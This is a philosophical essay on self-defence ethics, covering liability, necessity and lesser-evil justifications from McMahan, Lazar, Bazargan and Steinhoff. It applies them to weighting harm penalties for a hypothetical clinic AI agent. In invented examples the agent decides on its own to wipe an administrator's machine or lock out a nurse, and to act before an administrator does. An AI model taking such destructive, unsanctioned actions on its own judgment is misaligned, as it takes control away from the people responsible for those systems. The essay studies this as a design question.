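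The designer needs both of the earlier baselines to separate the two. Comparing the outcome with inaction identifies the losses the agent has caused, and comparing it with a world in which the records are intact identifies the losses it has let happen. Suppose that losses the agent causes count m times as heavily as losses it lets happen, with no loss counted twice. If the nurse loses 10 points by being locked out and m is 5, the agent will lock her out only to save the patients more than 50 points. If the harm to her were a broken hand, m would have to be far higher. This multiplier expresses the lesser-evil margin as a number, and none of the penalties described earlier includes it.

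When a harm is a side effect, Rodin concludes, the good that comes from the harm itself can't help to justify it. He imagines a surgeon who has promised his wife to be home by six and can manage it only by driving through the town centre at 200 miles per hour. The surgeon may well kill a pedestrian, and the chance to save a dying patient with the pedestrian's organs doesn't justify the drive. So if locking out the nurse frees a software licence that a colleague has been waiting for, the agent can't use that benefit to justify the nurse's loss. A penalty that counts only losses leaves the benefit out automatically, but the agent's task reward might still count it.

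### Splitting one harm between two justifications

Neither limit clearly fits Driver or Homeowner. McMahan thinks both can be liable to death, while Ferzan thinks neither is liable to anything. Bazargan proposes that they are liable to some harm but not to death, and that the rest of the harm can be justified as the lesser evil.

He begins by making a person's liability proportional to her share of responsibility for a threat. If Driver is 5% responsible for threatening a pedestrian's life, she is liable to no more harm than someone fully responsible for threatening a harm 5% as bad as death, which might be a broken wrist. The percentage applies to the total harm she threatens. A woman who carefully transports explosives and is 5% responsible for endangering twenty people is therefore as liable as someone fully responsible for endangering one, and so is liable to death.

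Adding a lesser-evil justification for the remaining harm isn't enough, as Bazargan shows with stipulated figures. Suppose full blame multiplies a person's liability by ten. Then 5% responsibility makes Driver liable to half the harm that her victim faces. The victim is 20 and would lose 60 years of life, so liability covers 30 years of Driver's loss and leaves 30 to be justified. If a lesser-evil justification must prevent ten times the harm it causes, killing Driver would have to save 300 years of life, but it saves only 60.

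Bazargan therefore discounts the harm to Driver beyond what she is liable to. Whichever of the two dies unfairly suffers more than she is liable to. But if the pedestrian dies, she suffers a second unfairness, because she bears the whole loss while Driver, who is more responsible for it, escapes. This is also his reply to the complaint that he uses Driver's responsibility twice, first to make her liable and then to discount the rest. The first step concerns Driver alone, while the second compares her with the pedestrian.

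Bazargan gives no figure for the discount, but on his own numbers it has to be very large. Driver's remaining 30 years, multiplied by ten, must come to no more than 60, so each year can count for at most a fifth of its usual value. This is a heavy penalty for someone who was only driving carefully to the cinema, and Lazar's objection to McMahan's account applies almost as well to the discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Steinhoff as a sceptic about combined justifications in general.

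The main argument for the proposal is that it explains why the number of people killed in defense matters. Suppose several careful drivers have lost control at once, and each will kill the same pedestrian unless stopped. Almost everyone, including philosophers who think that one such driver is liable to death, agrees that it would be wrong to kill them all. McMahan says that each killing leaves a "residual injustice", because each driver suffers more than her fair share, and that these injustices eventually outweigh the pedestrian's claim. Bazargan objects that McMahan can't use this explanation, because if the drivers are fully liable, killing them does them no injustice, and there are no injustices to add up. On Bazargan's own view, each killing infringes part of a right, and together these infringements soon outweigh the pedestrian's death. The same infringement explains why a driver's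 family should receive compensation.

Less comfortably, it also implies that if a person may resist someone who justifiably infringes her rights, as Steinhoff thinks Workman may, then Driver may fight back against the pedestrian, and each may try to kill the other. Bazargan accepts this. In a clinic, an administrator whose machine the agent was about to wipe might likewise be entitled to block the agent.

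The administrator's case shows how the split would work in a penalty, using invented numbers. His well-tested update is erasing the patients' records, a harm to them of 60 points. The agent can stop it only by wiping his machine, a harm to him of 40 points. His small responsibility makes him liable to 10 of those points, which are exempt from the penalty. He has a right against the other 30. At the rate for a bystander, which might be triple, those 30 points would count as 90, so the agent would leave the machine alone. For the administrator, they count at a discounted rate of 1½, which makes 45, so the agent would wipe it.

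The only change in the second column is that two administrators have independently installed faulty updates, either of which would erase everything, so the agent has to wipe both machines to save the records.

| | One administrator | Two administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from wiping | 40 | 80 |
| Exempt because they are liable to it | 10 | 20 |
| Remaining harm | 30 | 60 |
| Remaining harm at the discounted rate | 45 | 90 |
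| Patients' loss prevented | 60 | 60 |
| What the agent does | Wipes the machine | Leaves both machines alone |

In the first column, the clinic then owes the administrator compensation for 30 points of harm, not 40. In the second column, the patients lose their records, although the agent could have saved the records by wiping either machine if just one update had been faulty.

These results are sensitive to the estimate of responsibility. If the agent took each administrator to be liable to 25 points when he was liable to only 10, the remaining harm in the second column would fall to 30 and count as 45, and the agent would wipe both machines. Bazargan doesn't claim that anyone can measure responsibility finely, and suggests using steps of perhaps five or ten percentage points. On his figures, 5% responsibility makes Driver liable to half the harm of death, so overestimating her responsibility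 by one step would treat her as liable to all of it.

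## Choosing the defence that does least harm for its protection

A defence can be wrong even if it stays within the attacker's limit. If someone can stop a would-be murderer by killing him or by breaking his arm, neither is disproportionate to the threat, but killing him would be wrong because breaking his arm would be enough. Philosophers call this further requirement necessity. The bounded exemption covers only the harm that a necessary defence would have caused.

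The usual rule is to choose the least harmful means of stopping the threat. This works when the defences differ only in how badly they hurt the attacker. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) shows how the rule fails when the defences differ in other ways, and revises it step by step.

### Lazar's analysis

Suppose Defender can shoot Attacker in the arm or the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for her, but a shot at her leg might also hit a bystander. Defender should aim at the arm, so the rule has to count harm to everyone, not just to Attacker. Lazar argues that proportionality doesn't fully explain this, because if Defender were saving nine other people as well as himself, the risk to the bystander might be proportionate but would still be unnecessary.

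Counting everyone's harm equally would protect attackers too much. In Counterexample 1 from McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), a victim can disable her would-be killer either by breaking his arm or in a way that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She ought to break his arm, even though that is the greater harm, because the bystander isn't liable to be harmed. The same goes for harm to the defender. In Ledge, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victim can push Villain off a ledge, breaking Villain's leg, or jump off and break his own arm. It seems that Victim may push Villain, though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm. Lazar therefore compares *morally weighted* harm, in which an attacker's injuries count for less than other people's.

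Lazar judges whether defensive harm is necessary by what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence available to the defender. Suppose a hidden button under Defender's desk would raise an impenetrable barrier between him and Attacker. He doesn't know about it, and nobody could expect him to, so he shoots her dead. If all the facts counted, the shooting would be unnecessary. Lazar calls that standard "a very short route to pacifism", because it would make almost every defensive killing unnecessary: a bullet in exactly the right place would nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing her.

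He leaves open when evidence counts as available, which matters a lot for software. An agent might search a network's documentation for a less harmful command in less time than a person takes to draw a gun. A designer could therefore reasonably count as available any evidence the agent had time to look up before the damage was done.

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, thinks it asks too much of a defender to require even the least harmful means he could reasonably identify. In his view, the necessity requirement exists to stop defenders from accidentally violating innocent people's rights, so it demands only fair precautions. An agent would then have less reason to choose a milder defence the surer it was of whom it would hit. Whether unnecessary harm also wrongs the attacker is a separate dispute.

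Finally, Lazar considers the chances of success. Suppose disarming Attacker would break one of her ribs and have a 0.5 chance of saving Defender's life, while shooting her dead would have a 0.9 chance. A rule that Defender must choose the mildest defence that might work would require him to disarm her, even if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of saving him. The rule would give no weight to his survival beyond requiring some chance of it.

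One solution is to let Defender use the most effective proportionate defence, and forbid only extra harm that gives him no extra safety. The law of armed conflict works roughly this way. But suppose disarming Attacker would break her rib and has a 0.85 chance of success. Defender could kill her instead to improve his chances by 0.05. He could also largely ignore bystanders. Suppose he is protecting another victim as well as himself, and Attacker will use a bystander as a human shield if he shoots. If the risk to the bystander is proportionate, Defender could shoot even when shooting is only slightly more likely to work than disarming Attacker. Treating similar chances of success as equal doesn't help, because the same problem returns as soon as the difference is just large enough to count.

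Lazar concludes that necessity is a trade-off with no fixed cut-off. A defender must compare the chosen defence with each less harmful alternative, including doing nothing. In each comparison, the extra reduction in risk to the victims must justify the extra risk of morally weighted harm. If the defence fails any comparison, it is unnecessary. Lazar illustrates this with two numbers for each option, the weighted harm it inflicts and the weighted harm it averts. Inflicting 11 to avert 10 is worse than inflicting 10 to avert 10, because the extra unit achieves nothing. Inflicting 15 to avert 14 is also worse than inflicting 10 to avert 10, because it inflicts five more units of harm but averts only four more.

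Hurka (2008) made a similar argument about war in *Proportionality and Necessity*. He adds that a gentle alternative can carry dangers too, since failed diplomacy may give an aggressor time to build up his army. An agent on a computer network can often try the gentle option first, ending the intruder's session and locking his account only if he comes back. But ending the session warns him, and he may return with a faster way to delete the records, so the agent has to count that risk against starting gently.

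Since doing nothing is usually an option, a defence that passes Lazar's test is usually proportionate too. He describes an exception in which Attacker is about to break Defender's wrist, and Defender's foot is on a pressure pad. If Defender leaves his foot there, a dart will kill Attacker, and if he lifts it, a different dart will put Attacker in hospital for a year. Both harms are disproportionate to a broken wrist, but Defender should obviously lift his foot. So an agent needs a way to rank defences even when all of them are disproportionate. The bounded exemption provides one, because harm above the attacker's ceiling still counts in full.

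### Treating the milder defence as the default

McMahan reached a similar view independently. In his Counterexample 2, a victim can kill the two people who are trying to murder her, which gives her a 99% chance of survival but leaves her with a minor injury. Or she can stop them without harming them, with a 100% chance of escaping unhurt, in a way that kills a bystander. On the traditional reading of necessity, a defence must be the least harmful of those with the best chance of success, which rules out killing the attackers. But she plainly may not kill a bystander to raise her chance of survival by one percentage point and avoid a minor injury.

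Proportionality can explain that case, since the bystander's death isn't the lesser evil. McMahan therefore gives Counterexample 3, in which both options are proportionate. Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can kill all ten, which has a 99% chance of saving the 100, or kill only one, which is certain to save them but will also kill two bystanders as a side effect. McMahan thinks the third party must kill the ten and accept the slightly lower chance of success. He concludes that the necessary defence is the one with the morally best trade-off between the harm prevented and the harm caused.

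In Kill or Bruise, Victim can save her life either by killing Threatener, a highly culpable attacker, or by stopping him without harming him, but in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. It seems clear that she should bruise the bystander, even though he is not liable to any harm. If so, a defender should not always harm liable people before harming anyone else.

McMahan offers a method for these cases, though not a simple formula. The defender treats the milder defence as the default, then asks whether the extra harm of the harsher defence is proportionate to the extra protection it gives. Suppose Victim can save her life either by killing Threatener, which would leave her unhurt, or by a defence that doesn't harm him but still lets him bruise her. Killing him would give her only the extra protection of avoiding a bruise, and nobody may kill to prevent a bruise. If the milder defence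 would instead let him break both her legs, killing him might be proportionate to preventing that, in which case it would be necessary.

Even then, McMahan thinks that Victim could choose to accept the broken legs and spare his life. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her could not make that choice on her behalf if neither option were worse for the third party. The clinic's agent is in the third party's position. A patient may be willing to lose some of her own records to spare the intruder, but the agent is not free to make that choice about other people's records.

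When there are more than two options, McMahan suggests starting with the least harmful and comparing it with the others one at a time, keeping the better option each time. But he thinks this can go wrong, because option A may be better than B, and B better than C, while C is better than A. This can happen when something matters between A and C but not in the other two comparisons. An agent that had already discarded C would then choose the wrong defence. McMahan thinks this difficulty probably affects every method of ranking defences. A numerical penalty can't produce such a circle, since it gives each option a single number, but this assumes that whatever matters in one comparison matters in all of them.

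### How much weight the attacker's losses need

Lazar's and McMahan's cases limit how a designer can weight an attacker's losses. Counterexamples 1 to 3 show that these losses must count for less than other people's, though ignoring them altogether would also give the right answers in these cases. In Counterexample 3, killing all ten attackers leaves a 1% chance that 100 people die, or one death on average, while the other option kills two bystanders, so an agent that counted only innocent deaths would correctly choose to kill the attackers.

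Kill or Bruise shows why the attacker's losses must still count for something. An agent that fully excludes them from its harm penalty counts the bruise but not Threatener's death, so it kills Threatener.

The following table uses invented numbers to apply three weights to choices like Lazar's and McMahan's. A death counts as 1,000 points of harm, a broken rib as 10 and a bruise as 1. The victim's losses count in full, and the harm to the attacker is certain. The decimals are the victim's chances of survival.

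| The agent's choice | Weight 0 (full exclusion) | Weight 1/100 | Weight 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot or disarm, with equal chances | No preference | Disarms | Disarms |
| Kill, or stop the attacker harmlessly and let him bruise the victim | Kills | Stops him harmlessly | Stops him harmlessly |
| Shoot (0.9) or disarm (0.85) | Shoots | Shoots | Disarms |
| Shoot (0.9) or disarm (0.5) | Shoots | Shoots | Shoots |

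In the first row, full exclusion makes the agent's choice depend on whatever else is in its reward, such as saving a second of computing time. Any positive weight on harm to the attacker makes the agent choose the milder of two equally protective defences, so a small weight is enough to rank defences by necessity on the traditional reading.

A very small weight on harm to the attacker isn't enough for the trade-off reading. At a weight of 1/100, killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib adds only 9.9 points to the penalty, so the agent will kill her to improve the victim's chance of survival by one percentage point. Lazar's objection to killing for an extra 0.05 chance therefore applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that killing for a 0.9 chance of survival might be unnecessary if breaking the attacker's arm would give a 0.7 chance. Getting that result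 would require a weight of more than a fifth. The agent would then let five people murder somebody rather than kill all five, which is the same conflict as with Quong's thousand attackers.

McMahan's method can avoid this conflict if the agent uses a separate ceiling for each attacker. Suppose the ceiling is three times the harm prevented, as in the invented numbers for Slap. When disarming the attacker has a 0.5 chance of saving the victim, shooting prevents an extra 400 points of expected harm, so the ceiling on extra harm to the attacker is 1,200. The difference between death and a broken rib is 990, which is below the ceiling, so shooting is necessary. When disarming has a 0.85 chance, shooting prevents only an extra 50 points and the ceiling is 150, which the 990 exceeds. Only the broken rib is then exempt, and the agent disarms her. The designer can still count exempt losses at a very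 small rate to break ties, as Rodin's view suggests.

The agent can't work out what harm is necessary by looking at one attacker at a time. In a case called Multiple Threats, Attacker and Villain are independently trying to kill Victim. Victim can disable Attacker with 10 units of harm, which will also scare off Villain, or disable Villain with 20 units, which will also scare off Attacker. Each harm seems justified when compared separately with Victim's death. The agent has to compare complete defences to see that Victim should disable Attacker and leave Villain alone. It therefore has to find the best complete defence first and then calculate each person's exempt harm from it.

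### Better rescues and other rescuers

All these comparisons are between ways of saving the same people from the same threat. Kieran Oberman argues in *Killing and Rescuing* that this is too narrow. In his main example, as described in the University of Edinburgh's write-up of a talk he gave, you can save Victim from Attacker only by killing Attacker, and you can save a hiker with a snakebite only by driving her to hospital at once. You can't do both. On the standard view, killing Attacker is necessary because nothing else will save Victim. Oberman thinks it is unnecessary, because Victim and the hiker are both strangers to you, the reason to kill Attacker is to save a life, and you can save a life by driving the hiker to hospital instead.

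He supports this with a case in which a stroke is about to paralyse Victim's left side, and Attacker is about to inject a drug that will paralyse her right side. You have time to treat the stroke or kill Attacker, but not both. Victim will be paralysed on one side either way and doesn't care which, so killing Attacker to save her right side seems pointless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, Helen Frowe's Trolley Choice. Two trolleys are heading for five people each, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill Workman, while the second can be diverted down an empty track. It seems the bystander must divert the second. This is persuasive, but Workman has done nothing to lose his protection, so someone could accept the verdict and still deny that Attacker should be spared because a hiker happened to need a lift.

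A defender of the standard view might also say that preventing a murder is more important than preventing a death from snakebite. Oberman replies that even if it is, the difference may not justify killing. His view has drastic consequences, since almost anyone who could use lethal force to save people could instead save lives by donating to anti-poverty programmes. But he accepts that killing can still be necessary when the rescuer has special reason to favour the victim, when no equivalent rescue is available, when the alternatives are too burdensome, or when the rescuer has a professional duty. He also allows for reasons to kill other than defence, such as deterrence. The exception for professional duties would cover an agent whose job is to protect the clinic's records, so it wouldn't have to leave the intruder alone and look for a more peaceful way to do good. But if it had time to save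 only one of two patients' files, and one rescue would harm nobody, any positive weight on the attacker's losses would favour the harmless rescue.

*Necessity and Other-Defence* keeps the narrower view of which threats to compare but includes what other defenders could do. It returns to Driver, whose well-kept car is heading for a pedestrian, and adds a rescuer who can and will burst the tyres with a spike strip. This would only injure Driver, so the pedestrian may not kill her with a grenade. If only the pedestrian's own options counted, the grenade would still be necessary, because the pedestrian has nothing milder. The paper argues that defensive harm is meant to prevent unjust harm, not to punish, so what matters is how much harm the target suffers, whoever inflicts it. But if the pedestrian cannot know that the rescuer will act, killing Driver may still be permissible on the available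 evidence.

The clinic's agent can often remove this uncertainty by asking. If an administrator confirms that he is about to end the intruder's session, the agent has no need to lock the account. But if the administrator is about to wipe the intruder's machine, the agent would do less harm by quickly locking the account first. The agent has a reason to act before the administrator does because the intruder's losses are measured against a world in which the attack fails by itself, so they count no matter who causes them.

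### When the milder option is missing

A defender may also lack a milder option because of his own earlier choices. In Damage, Villain is trying to kill Victim, who has a Taser and a gun. Victim destroys the Taser, so he can save himself only by shooting Villain dead. It seems wrong to call the killing necessary just because he has no milder option left.

Schwartz (2020), in *Necessity Historically Considered*, argues that the necessity requirement applies as soon as the defender has good grounds to expect an attack. A defender who then fails to acquire or keep the mildest effective defence may be unable to satisfy it when the attack comes. Leaving the Taser at home could be as bad as destroying it, although this is less plausible the more burdensome it would have been for Victim to bring it.

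Schwartz argues that Victim still doesn't have to let Villain kill him, because killing Villain can be the lesser evil. Victim's shot is excessive harm, which is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, while Villain's attack is wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable. Jonas Haeg (2025) objects that third parties have no more reason to save someone from wanton harm than from excessive harm. He adds that Victim could permissibly kill several villains in Damage, which would not be the lesser evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haeg himself holds that a defender's past choices don't count when the attacker is culpable. When the attacker isn't culpable, those choices make the defence harder to justify but don't always rule it out.

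An agent whose designer gives it only drastic tools is like Victim without his Taser. Suppose the clinic's agent can wipe machines but can't end sessions or lock accounts. Wiping is then the mildest defence it has, so the bounded exemption covers the whole loss if it is proportionate, and the penalty doesn't reflect that a simple extra command would have prevented most of it. An agent could also cause this problem itself, for instance by deleting its locking tool to free up space.

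The designer could instead calculate the exemption as if the agent had every tool it ought to have. But if the agent can only wipe the machine, the excess harm would count in full, and the agent might let the intruder delete the records. The patients would then suffer for the designer's mistake. Haeg's distinction suggests a compromise. The designer could base the exemption on the agent's actual options when it faces a spiteful intruder, and on the fuller set of tools when it faces someone blameless, such as the administrator with the faulty update. This requires a judgement about blame, so it is much easier for the designer to supply the milder tools beforehand.

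In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose an unusually mild defence, an AI that guards a gun and can lock it. They imagine such an AI guarding the rifle used in the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. It would have locked the rifle when the gunman tried to use it in the car park. Compared with a world in which his attack failed by itself, he would have lost little more than the use of a gun, so even a penalty that counted his losses in full would hardly discourage this defence.

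They illustrate the idea with two simulations, which they call "confessedly simple". In both, a theorem-proving program receives a description of the situation and a set of moral rules in formal logic. One rule forbids preventing other people from achieving their goals unless the doctrine of double effect permits it. This doctrine permits acts with both good and bad effects only under certain conditions, including that the good outweighs the bad by some margin. In the first simulation, the program takes less than a second on a laptop to prove that the gunman's weapon must be locked. In the second, police officers want to shoot the gunman, which would save four of them. The program takes three seconds to prove that their guns must keep working.

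These results show that a program can derive the two verdicts quickly once it has the relevant facts and rules. They don't show whether an AI could recognise a gunman in a real car park, or how often it would lock the gun of someone acting in self-defence. For guns without such locks, Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that AIs across a city full of sensors could intercept armed attackers on their way to an attack. Lazar's analysis would also count the harm this surveillance did to everyone else.

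The simulations don't compare defences by how much harm they do, either. In the imagined version of the El Paso shooting, the gunman draws a knife after the AI has locked his rifle, and the police shoot him. A necessity test should check whether they could have stopped a man with a knife less harmfully. The closest condition in the paper's version of double effect requires the action to be unavoidable. Bringsjord and colleagues say this condition is quite difficult to formalise and leave it for future work.

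## Does an attacker lose all protection, or only some?

Philosophers who agree that unnecessary harm to an attacker is wrong still disagree about whether it wrongs him. The bounded exemption reflects the view that it does, because it counts this harm in full, as though he still had a right against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the dispute with two cases based on Helen Frowe's. In Jump, Gunman chases Victim to the edge of a cliff, shooting at him. Victim has a gun, but he also has a parachute that Gunman doesn't know about, so he can jump to safety at little risk. In Poison, Adversary has been slowly poisoning Victim for weeks. Victim has already swallowed a lethal dose, there is no antidote, and nothing anyone does to Adversary will save Victim.

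The clinic's agent could face either situation. Suppose it can move the patients' records, in a second and with no downside, to a server that the intruder can't reach. Moving the records then corresponds to using the parachute, and wiping the intruder's machine corresponds to using the gun. In the clinic's version of Poison, the intruder has already destroyed the records and every backup, so wiping his machine would save nothing.

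Almost everyone thinks Victim should jump. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine separates this from the question of whether shooting Gunman would wrong him. Internalists think it would. They hold that a person can be liable only to necessary harm, so neither Gunman nor Adversary is liable to defensive harm. Standard externalists hold that liability depends on what an attacker has done, not on what his victim can do about it, so both men are liable.

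Frowe, whose view the article defends, thinks that an attacker is liable to defensive harm only if harming him is a means of averting the threat. Shooting Gunman would avert the threat, so he is liable, but nothing can avert the threat in Poison, so Adversary isn't. Joanna Mary Firth and Jonathan Quong think that both men are partly liable. On their view, each has lost his ordinary right against defensive harm but keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others can avoid with little sacrifice.

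### Why liability needs something to prevent

McMahan, an internalist, starts with harm that can't protect anyone. In a case called Shock, Murderer is diverting a trolley towards Victim by holding down a lever for several minutes. Victim can send an electric current along the track, causing Murderer brief but intense pain. Murderer has strapped himself to the lever so that the pain won't make him release it, and Victim will die whether or not she sends the current.

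Victim might still have reasons to send the shock. Murderer might deserve the pain, or Victim might assert her dignity or deter other murderers by sending it. McMahan assumes for the sake of argument that none of these reasons applies, so the shock achieves nothing. He concludes that it wrongs Murderer, and he suspects that anyone who still feels otherwise hasn't managed to set the other reasons aside.

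His explanation builds on the earlier distinction between liability and desert. Desert depends entirely on what someone has done, whereas liability concerns how to distribute harm fairly when somebody has to suffer it. The liable person is the one whom it is most just, or least unjust, to harm. When all harm is avoidable, or when the victim will be harmed whatever anyone does, hurting the attacker doesn't spare anyone else.

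An externalist could reply that the shock should be compared with the wrong Murderer is committing, not with any harm it prevents, and that a painful shock is hardly excessive compared with murder. McMahan answers that this is how people work out what someone deserves, so liability would no longer be a justification separate from desert. Frowe makes much the same point about Poison, although she rejects internalism. Their agreement is a serious problem for standard externalism, but it doesn't settle Jump, where shooting Gunman would save Victim's life.

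McMahan's argument about effective harm uses a case called Second Leg. Threatener is rushing at Victim with a meat cleaver, and Victim has one bullet. She can shoot him in one leg, or wait until one leg is behind the other and shoot him through both. Either shot is certain to stop him. McMahan compares this with a version in which she has two bullets, stops him with the first and then shoots his other leg. The second shot clearly wrongs Threatener because he is no longer a danger. McMahan sees no moral difference between wounding the second leg with a second bullet and wounding it with the first, and concludes that the single shot through both legs also wrongs Threatener.

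Someone who holds Frowe's view could accept this verdict. As McMahan points out, the wound to the second leg doesn't help to stop Threatener, so it isn't a means of averting the threat and Threatener was never liable to it. This reply doesn't work in Jump, where shooting Gunman would stop him. McMahan relies there on his claim that nobody can be liable to gratuitous harm. An externalist can agree that the harm is gratuitous but deny that it violates Gunman's rights.

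### Whether the attacker may fight back

The main objection to internalism is that it seems to give attackers a right of self-defence. If Gunman isn't liable to harm, Victim threatens him unjustly by aiming at him, and people may normally defend themselves against unjust threats. But it is hard to believe that a would-be murderer may kill his victim because the victim could escape by parachute.

McMahan accepts a limited version of this result. In his example, Victim could retreat safely and call the police, but she is about to kill Threatener instead. McMahan thinks a passer-by may knock the gun from her hand, even if that injures the hand. Threatener may do the same, but only if he could not then resume his attack. On McMahan's view, neither the passer-by nor Threatener may kill her, because Threatener is more responsible than she is for the fact that either he or she will be harmed.

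McMahan himself raises a difficulty with this reply. In earlier work, he held that when one of two people must suffer a harm, the more responsible one is liable to it. That would make Threatener liable to be killed, which McMahan has just denied. It would be absurd if Threatener became liable only because Victim had decided to kill him. McMahan answers that a person can be liable in relation to one agent but not another. Victim would wrong Threatener by killing him, because she has the option of harming nobody. If the passer-by can stop Victim only by killing her, someone will die whatever he does, so he wouldn't wrong Threatener by leaving him to die.

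The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the attacker is more responsible. Gunman is more to blame than Victim, but Victim makes harm unavoidable by choosing to shoot instead of jumping. McMahan could avoid this objection by basing the limit on blame, but he treats liability as a matter of responsibility, so he would then need to explain why blame should determine who suffers the harm.

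Frowe's account explains the limit more simply. Gunman is liable, so shooting him does him no injustice, but Victim still has a duty not to inflict needless harm, and other people may enforce that duty to some extent. The Philosophers' Magazine article suggests that a bystander could break both of Victim's legs to stop him from killing the attacker, but could not kill or paralyse him. The enforceable duty explains why a bystander may hurt the victim at all, which McMahan had thought was hard for externalists to explain.

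Internalism also implies that an attacker can claim compensation. McMahan again accepts a reduced claim. If the agent wipes the intruder's machine when it could have moved the records instead, the clinic owes the intruder some compensation. But he should bear most of the loss, because he was more responsible for it than the clinic was.

Firth and Quong also doubt that internalism can explain why some unnecessary killings seem worse than others. Suppose Threatener attacks Victim only because someone has drugged him against his will and he believes Victim is trying to kill him. Victim could walk away but kills him. This seems worse than unnecessarily killing a malicious attacker, yet internalism implies that neither attacker is liable. McMahan replies that equal harms can wrong people to different degrees. If one reckless driver kills a man sleeping on the hard shoulder and another kills a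 man walking well away from the road, neither victim is liable, but the sleeper is wronged less because he took a risk that the walker didn't.

McMahan adds that many people think extra harm wrongs someone less if he was already liable to some harm. If they are right, the bounded exemption is a little too generous to the intruder. His photographs would still count, but somewhat less than the nurse's. A designer could keep the necessity limit and give less weight to harm beyond it when the attacker is culpable, though McMahan doesn't say how much less.

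### What makes needless harm wrong if the attacker has no complaint

An externalist has to explain why Victim shouldn't shoot Gunman if Gunman has no right against being shot. Steinhoff (2015), in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, argues that lacking a right against harm doesn't make the harm permissible. A 500-year-old oak tree has no right against being cut down, but that doesn't justify cutting it down. Similarly, he thinks a culpable attacker forfeits his right against any proportionate defence, even an unnecessary one, but that using an unnecessary defence can still be wrong.

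The legal scholar Joshua Dressler objected that if attackers forfeited their rights, a defender who killed one unnecessarily would have to go free, and the law doesn't allow that. Steinhoff answers that Dressler confuses the attacker's complaint with the defender's justification. In Steinhoff's view, described earlier, the necessity requirement is a precaution that protects innocent people from mistakes, which explains why the law can punish a killing that didn't wrong the person killed. This explanation works less well for Jump, where Victim knows exactly who Gunman is and what he is doing.

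People who attack by mistake are a harder problem for externalists. Homeowner mistakes an innocent visitor for the visitor's murderous twin, so she isn't to blame for threatening him. If he could save himself by stepping aside but kills her instead, it seems that he wrongs her and that her family could demand compensation. A standard externalist who thinks she is liable can say only that the killing was wrong in general, not that it wronged her. Steinhoff avoids this problem by restricting his claim to culpable attackers and letting innocent ones keep their rights against unnecessary defence. For the clinic's agent, his view would provide one exemption for the spiteful intruder and a different one for the hospital technician who attacks the clinic's server because he thinks it is attacking his own.

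The Philosophers' Magazine article also gives externalists a practical reason to require that force be necessary. Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law lets someone use lethal force against a person she reasonably believes to be a serious threat, even if she doesn't believe force is necessary. On Frowe's account, killing a culpable attacker unnecessarily doesn't wrong him, but the article argues against legalising such killings because defenders make mistakes about who is dangerous and who is culpable. A designer can likewise require the agent to avoid unnecessary harm without deciding whether the intruder has a right against it.

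### Whether sparing an attacker is a kind of rescue

In his later version of the humanitarian right, Quong explains the necessity requirement as a duty of rescue. Everyone has a right to be rescued from serious harm when this requires only a moderate sacrifice from the rescuer, and wrongdoers don't forfeit that right. A convicted murderer still has a right to be saved from a prison fire. Similarly, Gunman has a right that Victim spare him by jumping if this requires little sacrifice from Victim. If Victim shoots instead, he wrongs Gunman by violating this right, but he doesn't violate Gunman's ordinary right to life, which Gunman has forfeited.

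The account also limits counter-defence. A duty to rescue requires people to make only modest sacrifices, so breaching it makes Victim liable to only a small amount of harm, and Gunman isn't permitted to kill him. This keeps the intuition that Gunman has a complaint without giving him an innocent person's right to fight back.

Steinhoff's *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm* rejects Firth and Quong's assumption that attackers can forfeit one of these rights but not the other. Quong answers that rescue is a small burden on the rescuer and a great benefit to the person rescued. That is a good reason for the right to be rescued to be hard to forfeit, but it doesn't show that no crime could be serious enough to forfeit it. Steinhoff also denies that Firth and Quong have shown that unnecessary harm can be defensive. This objection seems too strong in Jump, where the shot would stop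 a murder even though Victim had another way to survive.

Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, finds a contradiction in Quong's account. If the attacker has forfeited his right not to be killed, the victim doesn't owe him a duty not to kill him. But if he keeps a right to be rescued, and rescuing him means not killing him, the victim does owe him that duty. Quong replies with the example of a bodyguard, whose contract to protect his client also gives him a stronger duty not to harm her. Fabre thinks the contract creates two separate duties. Likewise, a parent's decision to raise her child gives her both a stronger duty to protect him and a stronger duty not to hit him.

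Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, show that Quong's account can also require the wrong action. In their case, Conflict, Albert is trying to kill you, and a trolley is about to cut off three of Betty's limbs. You can press one of two buttons. The first stops Albert by severing one of his arms. The second severs all four of his limbs and, by a separate mechanism, moves Betty out of danger. If sparing Albert's other three limbs is just a rescue, he and Betty have equally strong claims, so you may press either button, or perhaps must toss a coin. But it seems wrong to cut off three more of Albert's limbs to save three of Betty's, when he had nothing to do with the trolley.

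We can put this disagreement in numbers using the multiplier from the earlier discussion of bystanders. Suppose each limb is worth 10 points, and harm the agent causes normally counts five times as much as harm it fails to prevent. If the extra harm to Albert counts only as a failure to rescue him, it adds 30 points, the same as Betty's loss, so the agent is indifferent. If it counts as ordinary harm, it adds 150 points, so the agent takes only one of Albert's limbs. Joseph and Pummer support the second verdict because they think attackers keep a strong right against being harmed further to avert threats they neither caused nor intended.

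They also point out that some philosophers think people have stronger duties to rescue those who are physically near them. If sparing an attacker were only a form of rescue, a defender would then owe less to a distant attacker than to a nearby one. Joseph and Pummer think it would be implausible for distance to matter to unnecessary defence, though they don't claim that it matters to rescue. If distance did matter to defence, it would have a large effect on a computer network, where almost every intruder is far away.

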